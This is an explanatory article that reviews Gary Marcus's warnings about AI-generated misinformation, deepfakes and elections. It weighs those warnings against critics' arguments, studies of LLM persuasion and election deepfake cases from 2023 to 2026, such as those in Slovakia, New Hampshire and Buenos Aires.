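# Gary Marcus's warnings about AI misinformation, deepfakes and elections

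## What Marcus predicted and why

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of how the technology industry builds artificial intelligence (AI). His doctoral work, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, examined how children learn the English past tense and how neural networks differ from children. He told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that his 2001 book had predicted the typical errors of today's chatbots. He also founded a machine-learning company, which Uber bought.

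From December 2022, Marcus warned that AI would flood public life with cheaply produced falsehoods and endanger elections. He made this warning first in his Substack newsletter, originally called The Road to AI We Can Trust and now called Marcus on AI, and then in interviews, a podcast, Senate testimony and a book.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on text to continue or respond to it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to deceive, though Marcus often uses "misinformation" for both. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did.

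### The essay of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Ten days later, in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, Marcus called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He reached this conclusion by combining three facts about them.

LLMs are unreliable. They make factual and reasoning errors, and they hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that have no basis. In Marcus's example, a model asked to explain why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may generate an answer saying that porcelain helps to balance the milk's nutrients. Anyone can also automate LLMs, using a short program that calls a model thousands of times, so nobody has to write each false story. And LLMs cost almost nothing to run, which puts the price of disinformation "on a path" to zero.

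Marcus gave figures for the last point. Russian troll farms, whose staff post propaganda under invented identities, spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election. By late 2022 a buyer could own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000, about what the troll farms spent in two weeks, and he expected the price to fall.

The comparison is looser than it looks, because it sets a running budget against a one-off purchase and the two do not buy the same thing. A troll farm pays for writing, but also for accounts and the time it takes to make them credible. In Aventine's *How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation*, a 2023 episode of his podcast *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus himself said that some of the bots that spread Russian disinformation in 2016 had been posting and commenting for at least two years to earn trust. He concluded that a laptop could now do the work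 of the whole army. In 2022 and 2023 a laptop could certainly do the writing, but the three facts do not establish whether it could also provide credible accounts.

Marcus said that for propagandists, hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He drew on the "firehose of falsehood", a model of Russian propaganda from a 2016 report by RAND, an American policy research institute. An error-prone tool would serve a traditional propagandist poorly, because persuading an audience of a particular thing takes a consistent story. In the firehose model, the propagandist wants the audience to be unsure what to believe, and many incompatible stories do that as well as one good one, perhaps better. In *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech...*, Kahn (2023) summarised RAND's conclusion that the aim is to sow confusion and destroy trust, until people rely on their social connections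 more than on experts. The limit on such an operation is the volume of material it can produce, which an LLM can supply.

By the essay's account, unreliability harms honest users, who pass on errors without knowing it, and does nothing to slow down dishonest ones. Marcus collected examples of both problems over the next year and a half.

### The examples outside politics

The December essay discussed two of them at length. In mid-November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model that falsely claimed, among other things, that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in March 2018. Researchers, including Marcus, objected at once, and reports spread that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Meta withdrew it after three days. This did little to reassure Marcus, because Meta had already released the model openly and described how it was built in a paper, and another company,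 Stability AI, was publicly considering its own version.

The other was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Users had begun posting answers from ChatGPT, and so many were wrong that the site imposed a temporary ban on such answers. Marcus called the danger to the site "literally existential" because if worthless answers swamped its more than 30 million questions and answers, programmers would leave and the site would die. He treated it as an early warning, and a mild case, since programmers are mostly not malicious and might stop when asked. Stack Overflow was still running in 2025, though with far fewer new questions than in 2022. The usual explanation is that programmers now ask chatbots instead. AI had a large part in this damage, but through competition rather than the flood of bad answers Marcus described.

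He applied the same reasoning to the whole web in a newsletter post of February 2023, which the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reprinted. His example, which the December essay had mentioned briefly, was a ring of fake websites claiming that the actress Mayim Bialek sold cannabidiol gummies. Such rings make money from advertising and scams. One bogus page attracts little traffic, but search engines rank sites higher when they link to each other, so a large enough ring can look legitimate. Content farms had long built these networks with human labour. An LLM removes nearly all of that labour, and Marcus thought that "sewers" of generated pages might eventually threaten Google more than any rival chatbot, because search results full of rubbish are useless.

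Marcus acknowledged in his post that he could show little. He did not know whether anyone had used a language model for the Bialek pages, most of which were a year old. He had also repeatedly asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a public sceptic of such worries, what share of the misinformation Meta removed came from language models. LeCun did not answer, and Marcus inferred that there might very well be a problem. A company's silence is weak evidence, but it does explain why the argument stayed speculative for so long, since outsiders had no way to measure that share themselves.

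By 2023 Marcus could point to real incidents. In the Aventine episode, he recounted how someone posted a fake image of the Pentagon on fire that May, verified Twitter accounts shared it, and the stock market dipped for a few minutes. In February 2024, in *deepfaked shit is getting real*, he passed on a CNN report about a company that lost $25 million after an employee joined a video conference in which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake. The employee had been suspicious but was still fooled. Both incidents were serious, but neither was an example of the firehose, because the harm came from one convincing fake in the right place for a short time rather than from a large volume of misinformation.

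The invented stories on X are closer to what he had forecast. In early April 2024, Marcus reported in *Information pollution reaches new heights* that stories made up by AI were trending on the platform and that X's own chatbot, Grok, was making things worse. He wrote that in the old days "we were just speculating", but that things had now changed, and that without a quick remedy "nobody will believe anything". AI text did reach a large audience in this case, but it did so because a platform promoted its own unreliable product, and no foreign state needed to act.

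### The turn to elections

The December 2022 essay mentions an election once, in the sentence about what troll farms spent in 2016, and makes no forecast about a coming vote. Marcus's election forecasts came in the spring of 2023, mostly outside the newsletter. None of the many posts from 2023 and early 2024 on Rubin's partial list has an election in its title. The closest is "The threat of automated misinformation is only getting worse", from February 28, 2023. In March, The Atlantic ran his essay "Why Are We Letting the AI Crisis Just Happen?", which warned that bad actors could use language models to manufacture falsehoods on an unprecedented scale.

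The election forecast followed within weeks. Marcus had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), an interview of April 5, he said his most immediate concern was the 2024 election, which was "going to be a train wreck". In his scenario, someone fabricates a news story that looks as if it came from an authentic publication, with photographs and several paragraphs of text, then puts out many variations of it, so that anything anybody says meets a countercampaign of "complete garbage". He feared that people would end up in a state where they "really don't believe anything". He also conceded that misinformation might already have risen "but we don't really know".

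Three days later, Marcus said in Kahn's article for Fortune that it was "hard to see how" AI-generated misinformation would not become "a major force in the next election". Readers have held him to this sentence more often than any other. He stressed speed and volume, and added a point missing from the December essay, that people could now write fluent prose in most languages without being native speakers. This removes one of the old giveaways of foreign propaganda.

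Marcus never defined "a major force". It could mean that AI fakes change who wins, that they move some votes, or only that they take up a lot of public attention. Whether the incident that opens Kahn's article counts depends on which meaning is used. On the eve of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, an anonymous account posted a cloned voice of the candidate Paul Vallas appearing to play down police shootings. Thousands saw it and some apparently believed it, but observers did not think it had much influence on the result.

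On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he told the senators that the new systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", that outsiders would use them to affect elections and insiders to manipulate markets and politics, and that "democracy itself is threatened". Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of models to manipulate and persuade, and to supply "one-on-one" interactive disinformation.

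The word "persuasive" marks a change from the firehose model, in which no particular lie needs to convince anyone. In the Senate, Marcus spoke of convincing lies and of chatbots that quietly shape their users' opinions. If the danger is persuasion, researchers should be able to find people whose beliefs or votes have changed. If it is confusion, the damage could still be large without any such people, and would show up as a general loss of trust.

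Marcus had some evidence for the second account. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Marcus argued that as such cases become more common, it becomes easier for people to dismiss real evidence, until "anybody can deny anything". A lawyer had told him that defendants were already beginning to claim that legitimate evidence was made up. Scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Marcus told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that most people would probably "simply despair, or believe what they want to believe". These are different outcomes, because people who believe what they want to believe have not stopped believing things.

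Marcus's last major statement before the US election was his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which MIT Press published on September 17, 2024, seven weeks before the vote. He titled its introduction "If we don't change course, we will lose society as we know it". In the book, he treats damage to democracy from AI-made misinformation as one of several harms that technology companies leave others to bear, as factories once did with their chemical waste. He told Hendrix that people were using generative AI for disinformation "that's going to undermine elections", but this time he didn't say which ones. In an interview quoted in eWeek's *Marcus urges GenAI boycott over harms*, he said he was most troubled by automatically generated misinformation and deepfakes, and the threat they pose to democracy.

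### What he wanted done

The December 2022 essay ends by proposing four remedies. Social media companies and search engines should follow Stack Overflow's example, refuse misleading automated content and remove users who regularly post it. Countries should consider treating misinformation somewhat like libel, so that courts can act when someone produces it with enough malice and in enough volume. Platforms should verify accounts far more strictly, using systems that can confirm users are human while keeping them anonymous. Marcus discussed this under provenance, or evidence of where content comes from and who or what made it. Researchers should build a new kind of AI that can check facts, by combining language models with databases and the explicit reasoning of older, symbolic AI.

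He later explained the last idea to Hendrix using Galactica's story about Musk. A good system would look for evidence that Musk died in 2018, find him in the news every day since, and reject the claim. He said the chatbots of 2024 could not do this. Chatbots now routinely search the web, which is part of what he wanted, but in January 2026 he still wrote that ChatGPT "can't be trusted with breaking news".

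During 2023 he added measures aimed at the companies. He told Kahn that developers should have to build in digital watermarks, hidden signals that let other software recognise AI-made content. OpenAI's free detection tool, which had no watermark to look for, worked in about a third of cases. In a TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global non-profit regulator. He proposed to the senators that AI systems undergo safety evaluations before release, modelled on clinical trials. In written answers of June 13, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for licensing and watermarking of every deployed generative system so that investigators could trace harms. He also asked for a framework making companies answerable for harm they cause indirectly, including when others use their tools for the "automatized production of harmful misinformation". By April 2024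 he was calling a label on all AI-generated content "almost the least we could ask for".

If, as Marcus's essay suggests, anyone skilled can copy the recipe for a model and run it privately, a hostile state will run one that leaves no mark. Watermarks and labels would then mostly appear on the output of people who were not trying to deceive.

Marcus also told Kahn that Congress should make it illegal to manufacture and distribute misinformation at scale, but the First Amendment makes such a law hard to defend. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to withdraw protection from speech. Libel is an exception, but it requires harm to a particular person, who can sue, and a public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false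 or recklessly disregarded the truth. A thousand invented stories about vaccines or polling places may injure no identifiable person, so the government would have to bring the case itself and decide what is true about matters on which its own members are campaigning. Marcus replied that the framers of the Constitution never imagined a machine that turns out endless convincing lies at the press of a button. His point about volume is fair, but the framers knew political lying well, and Kahn pointed to the anonymous pamphlets and scurrilous partisan newspapers of their day. The June 2023 proposal is easier to defend because it moves liability from the speaker to the maker of the tool, although a court would still have to decide which misinformation counts as harmful.

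### Five separate claims

Marcus tended to present his warning as a single argument, running from cheap text to the end of democracy. It contains at least five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

1. Falsehoods become nearly free to make. This is about the price of production and nothing else.
2. The volume of falsehood soars. Low prices make this possible, but it also takes people who want to publish more than they already do, and platforms that let them.
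3. AI misinformation becomes a major force in the 2024 US election. This is the only one of the five with a date on it. For it to come true, voters have to see the material and respond to it, which no amount of publishing guarantees.
4. People stop believing anything. This could happen without a single fake changing a single vote, and perhaps even with few fakes in circulation, if people hear enough about them to start doubting what is genuine.
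5. Generated rubbish pollutes the web and makes search useless. Here the motive is mostly advertising money, and it could come about in a country that never holds an election.

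## Why critics thought the fear was overblown

Most of Marcus's critics agreed that generative AI would make falsehoods cheaper to produce, but doubted that these falsehoods would reach many more people, or change many minds if they did. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and persuasion, made this case most fully in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They list Marcus among those who warned about the quantity of misinformation, and respond to that worry and two others, about its quality and its personalisation.

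### Supply and demand

Simon and colleagues argue that a larger supply would raise consumption only if misinformation were scarce, or if people wanted it and couldn't find it. Misinformation is already plentiful and rarely paywalled, and many false posts go unnoticed. Yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group have the same access as everyone else but differ in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Similarly, anyone online can find conspiracy theories, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

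Attention is another limit. A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and people can look at only so much in a day. If AI produces many more false stories but people have no more appetite or time for them, most of the new ones go unread.

If someone wants a particular falsehood, such as a story about last night's debate that makes the other side look crooked, AI can supply it faster than a person can. Simon and colleagues think this matters little, because audiences care less about a story's content than about the broad narrative it supports.

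A weaker point in the argument is its assumption that demand for misinformation is fixed. A New Yorker article had blamed "a crisis of trust and legitimacy" for the spread of paranoid falsehoods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied in *The Facts on Misinformation* that misinformation is itself a big contributor to that crisis. If so, the supply of misinformation creates some of the later demand for it. Studies that find distrustful people consume more misinformation can't settle this, because they don't show whether the distrust or the misinformation came first.

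Simon and colleagues were no more worried about better fakes than about more of them. Photoshop has let people make convincing false images for decades, and propagandists may choose not to polish their work because a slick article can look less authentic than a crude one. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Journalists can also use AI to make reliable content more appealing. Because people see reliable content much more often than misinformation, a small gain in its appeal offsets a large gain in the appeal of misinformation. The article cites an estimate that misinformation's gain would have to be 20 to 100 times as large to outweigh that of reliable content.

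An LLM can personalise a message for a single reader, but the sender still needs data about that reader and a way to reach them. Earlier research on microtargeting, or tailoring messages to particular people or groups, had mostly found small effects that varied with the context. Scholars disagree about how well microtargeting works, though *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) says most are convinced that it persuades, and suggests that LLMs may remove the labour that has held it back. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues mention chatbots that befriend people at scale and later feed them misinformation, but call the idea entirely speculative. Within two years, researchers were testing how well chatbots persuade people in conversation.

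### The cost of reaching people

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the main expense in spreading disinformation is distribution. They wrote *The LLaMA is out of the bag* in March 2023, after someone leaked LLaMA, a capable language model that Meta had meant for researchers. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is "not the limiting factor in influence operations", and added that Marcus would "no doubt have important counterarguments". Slightly weaker models had been public for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no documented case, outside a research study, of anyone using one for disinformation or scams. They proposed that people rethink the risk if no such reports appeared after a few more months with LLaMA in circulation.

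Their longer essay, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), applies the argument to the fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, one of Marcus's own examples. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred together, and a digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. An old photograph of another bombing might have worked as well. The hoax spread because the account behind it had a blue check on Twitter, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it.

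This argument is convincing for posts that one account sends to many people. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their LLaMA essay that the ability to hold a personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from LLMs, for both disinformation and fraud.

Yann LeCun relied more on the record so far, telling TIME in *Yann LeCun* (2023) that open-source generative models had been available for several years and "we have not seen a massive use of those things" for disinformation or the other purposes people feared. He compared AI to the printing press, which also let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but whose benefits were so large that society might want to live with the risk. He admitted that working at Meta, which was giving its models away, coloured his opinion to some extent.

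Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made much the same argument about elections. *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, published by CASMI, a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, likened his argument to states saying early in the pandemic that Covid hadn't spread there so far. The comparison is fair for 2023, when the tools were new and use was growing quickly. But an absence of cases becomes better evidence the longer it lasts, if somebody is looking for them. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted social media companies to study and report how much LLM-generated misinformation they carried, the figure Marcus had failed to get from LeCun.

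### A worked example from 2016

Research on Russian propaganda on Twitter helps quantify the critics' argument. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds during the eight months before the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, and 10% accounted for 98%. An exposure means that a post appeared in a user's feed, whether or not they read it. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents.

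Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They tested turnout only as part of a broader measure that also counted switches to the other candidate or to a third party. The posts weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show whether they had an effect.

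The following calculation illustrates what might have happened if AI had let the troll farm post ten times as much. It assumes 1,000 users and an average of 4 Russian posts per user per day, the figure for the last month of the campaign, and applies the concentration found over the whole eight months.

| Users | Share of exposures | Posts per person per day | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
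| 10 most exposed | 70% | 280 | 2,800 |
| Next 90 | 28% | 12 | 124 |
| Other 900 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The 900 users with the least exposure go from seeing one Russian post every eleven days to about six a week. That is a real increase, but the average user's feed also held 141 posts a day from national news media and politicians. Of the 36,000 extra exposures a day, all but 720 go to the 100 users who already had the most, and the top ten now have far more Russian posts in their feeds than anyone could read.

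Even this assumes that exposures rise in proportion to posts. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary users, so ten times the posts would produce ten times the exposures only if retweets also rose roughly tenfold. Volume seems to have mattered little, since 1% of the troll farm's accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds.

The result depends heavily on exposure staying as concentrated as it was. If the same 40,000 exposures were spread evenly, every feed would have 40 Russian posts a day, more than the average user saw from American politicians. Making text cheaper to produce wouldn't spread exposure that way by itself, but accounts that attract ordinary followers might, so the result is harder to use against Marcus's later warning about AI swarms.

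### Chaos, close races and speed

Marcus's best reply is that propaganda can work without persuading anyone, as in the firehose model. He returned to this point in a co-written Atlantic article, excerpted in the blog post *{Mis/Dis}information; Maintenance Debt* (2026), arguing that disinformation is a tremendous weapon mainly for "its ability to sow chaos". Eady and colleagues measured opinions and votes, so their results don't show whether people ended up more confused. Limited distribution still matters, because a post can't confuse someone who never sees it, but people can hear about a campaign without seeing any of it. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which fed doubts about whether the election was legitimate. If so, public alarm about the operation added to its effect.

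Another reply is that a small effect can decide a close race. The 2016 study can't quite rule this out. Its central estimate was that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, just inside that interval. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, and Wisconsin alone would not have given Clinton the presidency. A rainstorm or a single advertisement can also decide a close enough race, so the argument shows only that AI fakes could matter, which is a weaker claim than calling them "a major force".

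AI also removes limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. A person at a troll farm can keep up only a few conversations at once, while a program can run thousands. This does little for a post that nobody sees, but it could matter a great deal for one-to-one persuasion, which was previously too expensive on that scale.

### The persuasion experiments of 2025

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well LLMs could change the political views of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants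 moved 9.4 points towards the model's position, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2. Among recontacted participants who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Some of the findings favour the critics. Giving the model information about the participant made it only 0.43 points more persuasive, and telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. Other findings favour Marcus. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the settings that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. With the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. A small open-source model's persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate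 replies. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system could not run on a laptop.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found that written messages shifted opinions on policies such as a carbon tax, in experiments with 4,829 people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction clearly improved on a generic message. The experiments differ on how much conversation adds, but plain text produces much of the persuasive effect once people read it, and human propagandists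 could always write that.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. As Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a rating scale, which doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed sides. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, short chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

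By 2026 the claim that persuasion is too hard for AI had become difficult to defend. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding from attitudes to behaviour in two experiments with 17,950 responses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI beat skilled people at persuasion.

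All of this leaves the argument about exposure largely intact, because in an experiment the researchers supply the exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people through a website that pays them to take part in research. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations engaging. Still, they had signed up for a study and weren't scrolling past a stranger's post. The researchers call this a critical bottleneck and say it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI. If one voter in a hundred did, an effect of 9.4 points would shift the electorate's average opinion by less than a tenth of a point.

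Participants in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted. It is hard to say whether this made the AI more or less persuasive. People might resist less if they didn't know its aim, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that an AI is less persuasive once people see it as partisan. Outside the laboratory, rival campaigns would also be using chatbots.

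The difficulty of reaching an audience matters least where people already bring their political questions to a chatbot, because the company that runs it has the audience that a troll farm lacks. This is close to the danger that LeCun took most seriously. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he argued that a few American companies controlling everyone's "digital diet" would endanger democracy, however good their intentions, and that open-source models were the remedy.

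### What the critics wanted done

If distribution and demand are what limit misinformation, measures aimed at AI-made content miss most of the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that watermarking, provenance and detection were "barking up the wrong tree". They wanted platforms to strengthen fact-checking and share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that a hoax removed from one site couldn't move to another. They also wanted AI companies to bear more of the cost, perhaps through higher taxes. Marcus had proposed stricter account verification, which fits this argument fairly well, as well as watermarks, which do not.

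By the same reasoning, politicians are a bigger concern than anonymous trolls. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign ran an attack advertisement with AI-generated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist many Republicans had attacked during the pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that false narratives in political speech are not new. A campaign's money, followers and press coverage already give it the reach that AI can't supply, and a rule about AI images would leave it free to tell the same lie by other means.

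Simon and colleagues emphasized journalists, fact-checkers and trust in reliable news, with some room for media literacy and new professional norms on labelling and provenance. They didn't think governments should do nothing about AI, but they worried that excessive warnings could lower trust in accurate news as well. Their advice assumes that a country has such institutions to strengthen. Most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they said they couldn't rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere.

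## What happened in elections from 2023 to 2026

Arguments about AI and elections often mix up three questions: how much AI-made deception circulated, how many people it reached, and whether it changed votes. Lists of known fakes give a minimum for how much circulated. To measure reach, researchers need view counts, phone records or, best of all, data on what appeared in individual people's feeds, like the data Eady and colleagues had for 2016. To measure the effect on votes, they need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the fake, or at least survey the same voters before and after it appeared. Almost nobody has such a comparison for a real election deepfake, so most claims about effects, including the reassuring ones, rest on weaker evidence.

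### Five well-known cases

Kahn, not Marcus, cited the cloned voice of Paul Vallas, which appeared in Chicago in February 2023. An account called Chicago Lakefront News posted the recording, and Vallas's campaign denounced it as fake. Vallas then came first in the opening round, with about a third of the vote. He lost the run-off in April, five weeks later, but if the recording caused that loss, it is unclear why it didn't hurt him in February.

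The stakes were much higher in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a recording surfaced in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to talk with a prominent journalist about rigging the vote. Both quickly denied that it was real. It went viral during the "silence period" before the vote, when Slovak law bars the media from discussing the election. Robert Fico's party won with 23% of the vote, and Šimečka's got about 18%. Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Newspapers asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

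*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that this story leaves out most of what happened in Slovakia. Part of the evidence for it was that exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. A simpler problem is that exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and these people voted two days after the recording came out. Anyone it had won over to Fico would already count as a Fico voter in the poll, so a gap between the exit polls and the result is evidence that the polls were inaccurate.

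Fico had many other advantages. Websites and social media accounts had pushed pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. The government had collapsed in December 2022, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted it before the election. Support for Ukraine had faded as energy supplies suffered and refugees arrived, and 69% of Slovaks thought the refugees got preferential treatment. All of this would have helped Fico even without the deepfake recording. Showing that the recording cost Šimečka the election would require an estimate of how Slovaks would have voted without it, which his defeat alone doesn't provide.

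More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation, which makes the recording's effect harder to guess. Many of the people most ready to believe it probably never intended to vote for Šimečka, so it could take few votes from him among them, but it may have given some of them a reason to turn out. De Nadal and Jančárik do not conclude that the fake was harmless. Fico kept quiet about it, but other prominent politicians shared it with an audience that an anonymous account would have struggled to reach.

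In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Steven Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted ordering them and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. Biden, whose name wasn't on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call did much, since it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. It was also a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily.

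The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. The FCC had rules against deceptive robocalls long before voice cloning. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025. In a defence that had little to do with AI, he argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date.

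In August 2024 Donald Trump shared images on Truth Social suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and crowds of her fans supported him. The episode became a standard example of AI misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan note that many of the pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts were AI-generated, but that two showed a real Trump supporter and one post was labelled "satire". They could not tell whether the image of Swift herself was made with AI or ordinary editing software. Trump already had millions of followers, so he needed no help spreading the images. Three weeks later Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and wrote that the fake endorsement had persuaded her to be open about how she would vote. More than 400,000 people followed her link to a government voting website within a day. If the images changed any votes, they may well have hurt Trump.

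Just before the city of Buenos Aires elected half its legislature in May 2025, a video on X showed a fake Mauricio Macri, a former president of Argentina, dropping his own party's candidate and endorsing Manuel Adorni, the spokesman of President Javier Milei. The electoral authorities ordered X to remove it. The day after the vote, Marcus wrote in *AI may have just influenced Argentina's election* that the moment everyone had feared "may have finally come". He added that he was "not up on the details" and was pressed for time. His evidence was a letter from a reader called Luis, who thought the video might have had an effect.

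The headline made a city election sound like a national one, but the video could have decided who came first. Adorni's list got about 30% of the vote, the Peronist opposition 27% and Macri's party 16%, so moving 3% of all voters from Macri's party to Adorni's list would have been enough. Macri's party would have finished third either way, and because the city allocates seats in proportion to votes, first place brought more prestige than power. The letter gave no reason to think that the video had moved that many people, and Marcus did not look for one.

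### Counting the fakes

Famous cases are a poor guide to how common deepfakes were. The technology magazine WIRED kept a list of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, and Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not retaliate against them. These 39 also include chatbots that answered election questions wrongly, so the cases without deceptive intent were not necessarily harmless. The other 39 include four financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year when nearly half the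 world's population could vote.

They estimated that for each deceptive case, a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. The makers of one entry turned out to have hired a stage actor instead of using AI.

This is good evidence that the fakes in the news did not depend on AI. It is less relevant to Marcus's argument, which was about volume. A few hundred dollars is a small price for one video, but ten thousand variations at that price would cost millions, and AI can make them for very little. A list of incidents is also a poor measure of volume, since a thousand generated articles might appear on it as a single entry or not at all.

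A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would win. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. Kapoor and Narayanan cite ratios of more than twenty to one in Bangladesh and, from a fact-checker in India, roughly ten to one.

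These ratios compare numbers of items, and one widely shared deepfake could reach more people than seven obscure cheapfakes. They also depend on someone recognising AI content. That is often possible with video, but a false story written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person, so AI text is probably miscounted as human work. Still, with a ratio of seven to one, many items would have to be misclassified for AI to be the main source.

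Researchers at Purdue University maintain a longer record, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, and code each case for features such as whom it shows and its makers' apparent goals. The database is more useful for studying how people use political deepfakes than for estimating how many exist, because it includes only deepfakes that somebody has noticed and publicly reported.

The same weakness affects every count of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that WIRED's list may be missing many entries, but they point out that other lists are similar in size. One from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, has 133 entries and starts in September 2023. But lists that depend on publicly known cases will tend to be similar in size even when they all miss the same material.

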